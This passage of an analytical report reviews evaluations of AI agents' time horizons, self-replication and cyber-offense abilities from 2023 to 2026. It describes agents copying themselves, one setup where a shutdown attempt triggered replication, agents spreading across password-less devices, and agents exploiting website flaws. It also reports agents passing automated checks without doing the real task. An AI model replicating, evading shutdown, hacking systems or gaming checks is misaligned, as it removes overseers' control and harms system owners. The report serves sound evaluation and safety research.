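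The curve also provides a check on the 2023 replication study. GPT-4's 80% horizon is about one minute. A curve through that point and its 50% horizon gives GPT-4 roughly a one in nine chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour, and one in 25 for a task that takes four hours. Kinniment and colleagues' agents made 32 runs at the eight tasks that no agent completed. If those tasks take a person several hours, as installing or retraining a language model might, 32 failures are about what the curve predicts, though it also predicts an occasional success over repeated attempts.

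Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs by GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) and o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. These failures suggest what changed between the two kinds of model.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
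| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repetition, the most common fault of the 2023 agents, had almost disappeared. Giving up had become more common, but o1's failures came on harder tasks, so the two columns are not directly comparable. METR's 2024 guidelines had classed both faults as spurious, meaning easy to fix, and this proved true of repetition within about a year.

### Newer models and a newer suite

The original suite soon had too few hard tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks, and re-estimated 14 of its 33 earlier models. It left out the rest because companies had withdrawn them, they would have needed a different scaffold, or they had been far from the frontier. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error, but some changed substantially. GPT-4's estimate fell from 5 minutes to 4, and that of its November 2023 version from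 9 minutes to 4. Comparing one model's old figure with another's new one could therefore show a twofold difference even when their new figures are the same.

| Model | Released | Suite | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Original | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | Original | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original | 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Original | 110 minutes |
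| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Original | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.1 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1.1 | About 12 hours |

The last figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher who advised against taking the figure literally. METR had first published 14.5 hours, then corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 completed most of the suite, leaving few long tasks to show where it failed. Human completion times for many of those tasks were also guessed rather than measured.

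Even an interval that wide constrains the growth rate fairly well. Going from GPT-4's 4 minutes on the same suite to 5.3 hours takes 6.3 doublings, and going to 66 hours takes almost 10. Over the 35 months between the two releases, that is one doubling every 3.5 to 5.5 months. Even the slow end of that range is faster than the old seven-month trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already noticed the faster growth and estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

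Reinforcement learning may explain the acceleration, which coincided with its spread and appeared mainly in areas suited to it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for a similar acceleration in other measures and found it in three. These were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check a model's answers and reward correct ones. Epoch AI found no clear acceleration in a measure that tested models without tools, a setting that recent training had not focused on, though it had little early data for that measure.

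In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Sixteen hours is 240 times GPT-4's horizon, or nearly eight doublings. Above that level, the suite can show that a model is far better than GPT-4, but it can't reliably measure by what factor.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on public models' ability to do AI research. Its full title adds that this ability is "getting harder to measure". Megan Kinniment had led the 2023 replication study, and Beth Barnes again contributed. METR's new set of tasks included some estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated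 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, though results on the open-ended tasks were different.

### How accurate are the minutes?

The horizon depends on the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They estimated how difficulty varied with length from METR's results for 26 models on suite 1.1, requiring only that longer tasks never became easier on average. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than the linear model on all 12 accuracy measures they tried, although the margin was not always statistically clear.

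The curve relating task length to difficulty for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. In the flat stretch, a task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 4 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line fits worst for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lie in this stretch, and some of their horizon estimates moved outside METR's original margins of error.

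A modest gain in ability could take a model from a time horizon of 4 minutes to half an hour. The early gains of GPT-4's successors are therefore less impressive than they look when measured in minutes, and a short horizon leaves a smaller safety margin than it seems to. On the original suite, 2.5 of the 4.3 doublings between GPT-4 and o3 lie below 30 minutes.

The correction changes the horizons in minutes much more than the estimates of the models' abilities. Nguyen and Fithian's method also estimates each model's ability directly, from which tasks it completed. When they rescaled these abilities and plotted them against METR's horizons, the two sets of points were almost identical. So METR's chart may show ability well but in a misleading unit. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the published figures.

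Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, which is that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Claims that progress is exponential or slowing may therefore describe the measure instead of the AI. This seems right, and it rules out saying that o3 was "20 times as capable" as GPT-4. But a safety threshold only requires ranking models by capability and estimating when one will reach the threshold. If a company has decided that an agent able to complete certain eight-hour tasks needs stronger safeguards, it can estimate when a model will be able to complete them without assuming that each doubling of task length is an equal step in capability.

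The human times are another source of error. METR treats each one as exact, although it may rest on only a few attempts. On the longer tasks, 272 of 558 human attempts failed, and METR left these out when it calculated task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how these uncertainties affect the horizons. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

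Applying that factor to the original figures gives a range of 2 to 12 minutes for GPT-4 and 48 minutes to over four hours for o3. But an error of this kind shifts both figures by the same proportion, so the 20-fold ratio between them stays the same. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, the growth rate would also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for those tasks would be artificially short. The published data can't show whether this happened.

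Kwa and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. They had more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and a suite that happened to contain easy ones would raise every model's horizon at once. The slope is also more useful for judging the 2023 forecasts, which depended on the rate of improvement.

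### Messy work and work that needs judgement

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But performance on the messier half had improved about as fast as on the rest, with no sign of a plateau.

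METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond the original suite to other fields and again found exponential growth, but the horizons differed in length. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems, concluded that a horizon summarizes performance on one benchmark and is not a fixed property of the model. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes therefore describes its performance on software tasks like METR's.

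For its November update, METR tested models on work that no program can grade. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. But the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

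Two days before METR's update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how agents performed on work that the company's researchers had given them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

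Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these internal results, and similar ones from Google, with METR's scale. Naam found that, at 80% reliability, METR's scale implied a horizon 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the most capable models in September 2026, the scale implied 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

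Part of the difference between those numbers comes from how they were compared. METR had not measured these models. Naam inferred their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation into the range that METR calls unreliable. The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. If one in five of the tasks that employees hand over is impossible or badly described, no agent can reach 80% on them at any length. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison.

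The gap is much smaller at a 50% success rate. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of perhaps two hours on that work. METR's suite shows a horizon several times longer, rather than a hundred times longer, for the leading models of 2026. Success also falls off much more slowly with task length in OpenAI's offices than in METR's suite. The 50% horizon in OpenAI's offices is about ten times the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's tasks. One would expect this if many short jobs fail for reasons unrelated to their length.

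Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. That record covers only four months at one company, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall at Epoch AI, where none of six leading models did the organization's real work to the standard it expects of an employee. METR's suite probably overstates what the agents of 2026 can do unsupervised in an ordinary office. It also overstates what GPT-4 could do, but no internal records from 2023 exist to show whether it does so by more or less than for the 2026 agents.

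### What a long horizon says about danger

The alarm in 2023 was about agents that could replicate and gather resources. To do this, an agent has to open accounts with companies that check identities, pay bills with money it has earned, and keep running after somebody notices it. METR's tasks involve almost none of this. They are self-contained, and in nearly all of them nobody is trying to stop the agent. A model could therefore complete every eight-hour programming task in the suite and still be unable to keep paying for its own server.

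Reliability is another obstacle, since errors accumulate over a plan with many stages. Surviving for months also isn't one long task in METR's sense. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but an agent that has to keep itself running wouldn't survive failing many of them.

A short horizon is stronger evidence of what an agent can't do than a long one is of what it can. An agent that usually fails at ten-minute computer tasks cannot run a business that pays for its own servers, so GPT-4's horizon supports what Kinniment and colleagues said about their agents in 2023. By the spring of 2025, that argument no longer applied to OpenAI's best models. It never applied to short harmful tasks, such as writing a convincing phishing email, which takes a person a few minutes.

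## Later tests of self-replication

A long time horizon on programming tasks is only indirect evidence that an agent can replicate itself, so evaluators also kept testing replication directly. Between 2024 and 2026, agents began to succeed at one part of replication after another, usually under conditions easier than those in the real world.

### GPT-4o's hundred failures

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on tasks much like those of the year before. In one, the model had to use a cloud account to run an open-source language model that could answer requests from other programs. This is close to the GPT-J task that every agent failed in 2023. In another, the model had to build a go-between for OpenAI's own service that could help a fraudster, much like the fake service in Anthropic's alarm. Some trials used easier versions that gave hints or covered only part of the task.

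GPT-4o failed all 100 trials. If the trials were independent, a model with a true success rate of 3% would do that only about one time in 20, so a rate much above 3% is unlikely. By the same calculation, the previous year's 32 failed runs made only rates much above about 9% unlikely.

OpenAI found that in most trials the model managed single steps, such as logging in to the rented machine, but then lost a lot of time to simple mistakes, such as inventing a fact or misusing a software interface. No trial succeeded. A few passed the automated check, but staff looked closer and found that the agent had failed at the underlying task. In one case it had started a server that accepted requests in the right format but had no language model to answer them. METR tested GPT-4o separately on 86 tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4.

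This was a good measurement of GPT-4o, but because errors accumulate, a score of zero on a long task gives little idea of how far off success is. On a ten-step task, an agent that completes each step 60% of the time will finish 0.6% of its runs and will probably score zero in 100 trials. At 95% per step, it would finish 60% of its runs.

### Open models that copied themselves

Four months after OpenAI published those results, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two weaker models could already replicate themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. They told each agent to replicate itself on the machine where it was running, then did not intervene. A trial counted as a success if it ended with a separate,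 running copy that worked like the original. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten.

With only ten trials each, the true rates could be anywhere from about 19% to 81% for Llama and from 55% to almost 100% for Qwen, but even the low ends of these ranges are well above zero.

The researchers used a scaffold similar to those of OpenAI and Google, except that the model also had to list what it did not yet know and plan three actions ahead. Some runs took more than 30 steps. When one agent found that the machine lacked the standard tools for a check, it wrote a replacement and fixed its own errors over about seven rounds. Other agents did badly in ways familiar from earlier tests. In three trials Llama never worked out how to replicate, and sometimes it started a dummy server in place of a language model, as GPT-4o had done. In another failed trial, the agent shut down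 the model that was running it.

The main objection is that the researchers gave the agents much of what they needed. Each agent started in a folder that contained its own code and weights. The machine had scripts for starting the model and eight data-centre chips, enough to run two copies at once. The agent didn't have to open an account, buy anything or get past any security. In an earlier round with two computers, an agent copied itself from one to the other, but both belonged to the researchers and shared a local network. The team then moved to a single isolated machine for safety.

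According to *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, the task was about as complex as those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That comparison is hard to accept for the OpenAI task described above, which required the agent to set up a model on a rented machine. The result is real but narrower than the title suggests. The paper leaves earning money and obtaining chips to future work, so the experiment fell far short of the profitable replication in the wild that OpenAI's 2023 policy rated critical.

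It still matters for the 2023 studies because both models date from before RL-trained agents were widely available. Older scaffolded agents could reliably do one part of ARA once somebody had handled the rest.

The choice of open models also matters, because an agent that holds its own weights doesn't depend on a developer's servers. An agent run by a closed model such as o1 can copy its own program, but Pan and colleagues point out that the copy would stop working when OpenAI shut down the servers it relies on.

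The team also tested two cases that were more alarming. In one, added code triggered an instruction to replicate when somebody tried to shut the agent down. In the other, the agent had to pass the instruction to replicate on to its copy. Each model succeeded at least once in both cases, but Pan and colleagues gave no success rates. A person supplied the goal every time, so the experiments are evidence of ability and not of any inclination to escape. Neither model refused the instruction to replicate in any of its ten trials.

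### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the parts of replication separately. It released RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations, in April 2025. They cover four stages:

- obtaining resources, meaning money and computing power
- obtaining the model's weights
- replicating onto the new computers
- persisting there, so that the copy keeps running and keeps its access

The Fudan experiment did not include the second stage because the weights were already in the folder. The fourth stage goes beyond installing a copy, which was as far as most of the 2023 tasks went. The newer tasks, all simplified versions of the real actions, include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

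The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which followed in December, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

The first of those figures supports what Kinniment and colleagues said about their agents. A different team, using different tasks, also found that the best model of early 2023, presumably GPT-4 or something close to it, failed almost everything. This is some evidence that the agents failed because of the limits of the models of the time. The second figure shows that by the summer of 2025 the finding was badly out of date for most of the parts the Institute measured.

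Over roughly the same period, the success rate in the Institute's tests on software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. Replication skills seem to have grown along with general skill at computer work, and a developer would not have had to train models for them.

An agent that scored 60% on the separate tasks would manage a full replication much less often. If it had to complete one task from each of the four stages, with a 60% chance at each, it would get through all four 13% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because the models' success was uneven across the stages. In the Institute's tests of the five best models in the third quarter of 2025, the models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to replicate onto the new computers and to keep their access.

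In the Fudan test, by contrast, copying was the part that worked, probably because of how much the testers supplied. Starting a second copy from files in the same folder takes much less work than setting one up on an unfamiliar machine and keeping it running.

The UK AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. It had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to. But it warned that its tests may underestimate what models can do at their best.

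### Whole runs, from start to finish

In May 2026 Palisade Research, the group behind the hacking-puzzle experiments, published an end-to-end test of whether agents could hack into other computers and replicate there. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the share of runs that succeeded from start to finish rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

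An evaluator who had seen only the first scores, 6% and 0%, could easily have concluded that both companies' models were far from being able to self-replicate and would remain so for a while. The scores also differed so much between companies that a forecast based on OpenAI's models would have been much too low for Anthropic's.

The experts who spoke to Live Science thought it was too soon to panic. The test was limited because Palisade has no copy of either company's weights, so an agent could not have copied the closed model directing it unless it stole them. Without them, it could copy only its own program and would have to keep paying for access to the model, like the agent that ARC imagined in 2023.

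In August, the newsletter Import AI (2026) described a study that measured an agent's success at each stage of a full run. The agent found a weakness in its surroundings about 80% of the time. It exploited the weakness in about 53% of those cases, and it replicated in 88% of the cases where the exploit worked. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%. The agent had ready-made tools for the copying steps, and without them its success rate at the last stage would presumably have been lower, as it was in RepliBench.

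### Anthropic's experiments of October 2026

All of this still pointed to data centres, because a capable model normally needs expensive chips. The owners of those chips tend to notice when somebody else uses them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two Anthropic researchers, examined whether small models could self-replicate without a data centre. They had in mind cheap household devices that connect to the internet, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. Nobody could shut down a program from one place if it were spread across such devices.

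The researchers first checked whether the hardware was good enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that they divided Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, among 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it at 0.39 tokens per second, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. At that rate, a reply of a thousand tokens would take about 43 minutes. The researchers had put the pieces of the model on the boxes themselves, so this test shows that the hardware can host a model but not whether a model could copy itself there without help.

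In the next experiment, which tested installation, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. 量子位 reports that it installed a different model of similar size. When small models left notes for the copies that followed, the success rate at this kind of set-up rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

To test the whole process, the researchers built an isolated network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and placed an agent on one of them. The agent had to find the other machines, spread to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

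Barnes had described GPT-4 in almost the same words in 2023. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the small open models of 2026 seem roughly as capable as the best model of 2023, though anyone can download and retrain the newer ones.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 at this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small models able to spread their own weights may be possible soon after. The first half is a better forecast than most from 2023 because it gives a level and a date, and the test already exists, so anyone with access to it can grade the forecast in January 2027. The second half can't be graded in the same way because it has no date.

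### How much of this is new?

The tests were easier than real conditions. Reuters notes in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) that the researchers had removed some of the security steps. Nolan quotes much harsher criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system. Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that access to the target machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated", so an agent needed no password. He thought the experiment did not show what the headline claimed, even though it was designed to succeed.

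The missing passwords are a stronger objection than the agents' instructions to spread, which matter little in a test of ability because a criminal could give the same instructions. ARC's threshold in 2023 was just as lenient, which made a failure reassuring, but a pass under such a lenient threshold proves much less. Many cheap devices are badly secured, but the experiment did not measure how many of them an agent could get into.

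The most damaging criticism is that the experiments did not show self-replication at all, because the controlling model ran elsewhere. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records this complaint, which fits 量子位's account of the test, in which GLM-5.2 was installing a separate model with 8 billion parameters. A large model that installs a small one has shown the skills that replication needs, but it has not reproduced itself, and the small model may be unable to continue the process. The Fudan agents had a far easier task but came closer to self-replication in the strict sense.

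Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems", and there is a good case for that. Malicious programs have long spread between computers without AI. A network called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them television boxes and cheap routers of the kind Anthropic's researchers had in mind. An AI version would spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. It would also have little computing power. 量子位 reports the researchers' estimate that two million devices would together equal about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which a small company could rent.

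The ability to cope with the unexpected would be new. An ordinary malicious program contains instructions for the devices its author knew about, while an agent could work out how to use an unfamiliar one. The eight successes on nine types of hardware are the best evidence for this, and none of Kurtzer's quoted objections applies to them. However, those successes involved only installation, on machines that the researchers had given the agent.

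### The results against the 2023 definition

The later tests cover the four parts of ARA very unevenly.

| Part of ARA | What later tests showed | What made it easier | Not shown in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | The best models of 2025 did relatively well on tasks for obtaining money and computing power (UK AI Security Institute) | Simplified versions of the real actions | An agent that covers its own running costs |
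| Obtaining computing power | The same result, plus agents that took over other machines in 2026 | Simplified purchases; in Anthropic's test, machines without passwords | Keeping that power once the owner or provider objects |
| Installing copies | Open models copied themselves in 14 of 20 trials (Pan and colleagues); GLM-5.2 put a smaller model on all eight machines in four of five trials | Files and chips supplied in the first case; some security steps removed in the second | A leading closed model that copies its own weights onto computers it has obtained |
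| Changing course | Agents worked around missing tools and set up models on unfamiliar hardware | The obstacles were technical, and nobody was fighting back | Recovery after a bank, a cloud company or a defender steps in |

Agents have improved most at installing copies. In 2023 no agent could install even GPT-J on a rented server, and by 2026 an open model could set up a working language model on a network of machines. The least evidence is on whether agents can earn money. The experiments of 2026 mostly bypassed this step, because an agent that takes over other people's computers doesn't have to pay for them. This is a valid route to replication, and perhaps a likelier one than the self-supporting business that the ARC team imagined, but it requires the agent to stay hidden instead of earning money.

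None of these experiments combined all four parts, and none ran long enough to show whether a population of copies could last for months. The experiments also simplified different parts of the task. The Fudan agents copied themselves but had everything they needed at hand, while GLM-5.2 had to find its targets and spread something other than itself. The best results from each row therefore can't be added together as evidence of a working replicator.

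A realistic test would have to let an agent deal with actual banks, cloud companies and strangers' devices, and the evaluator might not be able to stop the agent. As agents improve, this missing evidence becomes more important and more dangerous to collect.

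## Tests of cyber and biological misuse, then and later

A model that can't keep itself running may still help a person do harm. Evaluators in 2023 and early 2024 also tested whether language models would help people break into computers or plan a biological attack, and they mostly concluded that the models added little. But apart from a few cyber studies, they tested the models as chatbots, with a person typing questions, reading the answers and doing the rest of the work.

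### GPT-4 as a hacker's assistant

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it called the model's cyber abilities "not vastly superior" to those of earlier language models. OpenAI had hired outside security experts to test whether GPT-4 could help find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 could explain some flaws if the program fit in its context window, but it did poorly at building working attacks. OpenAI concluded that the model was no improvement on existing tools for scouting a target, exploiting flaws or moving through a network, and was worse at finding new flaws. It was more useful for drafting phishing emails.

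OpenAI attributed GPT-4's limitations in cybersecurity operations to its tendency to invent facts and the limited amount of text it could take in. Both weaknesses matter less in an agent, which receives the results of its actions and can keep long files outside the prompt. A chat test was therefore a poor basis for claims about what GPT-4 could do as an agent.

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft added evidence from real users when they reported shutting down the accounts of five hacking groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly looked up public information, translated texts, searched for coding errors and wrote simple scripts. OpenAI said this fitted its earlier expert tests, in which GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond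 those of non-AI tools. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) says the groups used AI as "another productivity tool" and that Microsoft had found no significant attacks using the models it monitored.

These reports described how some people used the models and did not measure what the models could do. The companies could report only on groups they had identified, and Microsoft called the activity early-stage. OpenAI's claim about GPT-4's ability still rested on the expert tests of the year before and applied only to its current models. The way people use models also changes more slowly than the models' abilities. Models had become far more capable by 2026, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors still typically combine AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts.

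### GPT-4 as an agent

The same month as the two company reports, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported a very different result from putting GPT-4 in a simple agent. The University of Illinois researchers gave the agent a web browser, a command line, a Python interpreter and six public documents on web security. The targets were test websites with 15 different flaws, from simple to hard. The prompt did not say which flaw to look for, nobody helped the agent, and each attempt could last up to ten minutes. The agent reached its goal on 11 of the 15 flaws within five attempts.

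In April, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) turned to real software in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is already public but that some users have not yet repaired. The agent attacked copies of the software in an isolated environment. It exploited 13 of 15 flaws when it could read their public descriptions, but only one when it could not.

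GPT-4 was thus much better at using a flaw than at finding one. Without the descriptions, it identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of those. Fang and colleagues suspected that better planning and a division of labour would help. Two months later, IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024) described a system in which a planning agent divided the work among other GPT-4 agents. The system exploited about half of 15 flaws that had become known after the model's training data ended, with no advance information about them.

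| Study | Targets | Did the agent know the flaw? | Success within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, one agent | 15 flaws on test websites | No | 73% |
| April 2024, one agent | 15 public flaws in real software | Yes | 87% |
| April 2024, one agent | The same 15 | No | 7% |
| June 2024, team of agents | 15 newer flaws in real software | No | 53% |

The rise from 7% to 53% is only a rough measure of what teamwork added, because the two sets contained different flaws and had only 15 each. One success in 15, the 7% result, is compatible with a true rate as high as about 32%. Even so, the gain was probably much larger than the eight percentage points METR got by improving its own GPT-4 scaffold.

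GPT-4 did far outperform GPT-3.5 on these tests. GPT-3.5 succeeded against one flaw in the February study and none in the April study, and eight open models succeeded against none in either. The comparison has two weaknesses. Fang and colleagues report that their GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023, so they tested a newer version than OpenAI's experts had. The weaker models also failed largely because they used the tools badly, which a scaffold designed for them might have partly fixed.

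OpenAI's judgement was a model claim with no stated budget of effort. It may well have been right about GPT-4 in a chat window, but for GPT-4 in any program that users might write, it held for 11 months at most, if the newer version counts as the same model. Such a program was not hard to write, since the February agent needed as few as 85 lines of code and the April one 91.

The February study also shows how easily an evaluator could have missed the ability. When Fang and colleagues removed the six documents and the detailed prompt, the agent's success rate fell from 73% to 13%, not far above GPT-3.5's 7%. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 had similarly understated GPT-4 Turbo's ability by forbidding it to reason in writing.

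These results don't show that GPT-4 was a serious threat to ordinary websites. Fang and colleagues also had their best agent look for flaws in about 50 real sites, chosen because they looked old and badly maintained. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information. The agent in the April study could search the web, so published accounts of the flaws may have helped it. The researchers also withheld their prompts for safety reasons, which makes the results harder to check. They compared the agent with two common open-source security scanners, which found nothing, but such scanners can't carry out attacks by themselves, and they don't cover some of the types of flaw in the test.

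### From practice tasks to whole networks

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since late 2023, so its results are the best public record of how those skills changed after GPT-4. It tests individual skills, such as finding a weakness in a program, and whole attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Tasks for a person with under a year's experience | Just over 10% success |
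| Late 2025 | The same level | 50% success |
| 2025 | Tasks that usually need over ten years' experience | First success by any model |
| Spring 2026 | The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 runs; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Spring 2026 | Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, a better-protected company network | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

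The UK AI Security Institute also calculates time horizons for cyber tasks, using METR's method. In early 2023, models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, the Institute reported, that had risen to over an hour. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the Institute revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

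The difference between those two estimates matters to anyone planning defences. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every eight months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 34-fold. A two-year forecast made in November 2025 by people with privileged access to the models would have been too low by a factor of about four, based on the February figures alone.

The measurements probably understate the models' abilities. To keep results comparable over time, the Institute used a simple scaffold and stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, a limit it considers low. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that the Institute could not calculate a horizon for them. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time even with the limit. Weaker models' results can also depend heavily on the token limit.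 *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that performance rose steadily each time the computation per attempt was multiplied by the same factor, with no plateau. A low score under a small limit is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can use more computation.

The ranges, by contrast, overstate what an attacker could do in practice. The early ones began after the attacker had already gained a foothold, and the AI Security Institute notes that they had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy fixes some of these weaknesses. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that it has stronger security controls and that its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra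 and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which would be unlikely if its true success rate on this network were below about 78%. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while Fang and colleagues had estimated that hacking a single test website with GPT-4 cost about $10. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, that no security team was watching, and that OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off. The test is therefore weak evidence of what a customer could do with the public version, but stronger evidence of what somebody could do with an equally capable model that has no safeguards. That is why Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports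 in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had made claims about later models in February 2024. "Limited, incremental" would have been wrong as a forecast for the next few years' models, because a model first completed expert-level tasks in 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy and the next generation succeeded every time, so Sol's result would have been just as misleading as a forecast.

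### OpenAI's own ratings

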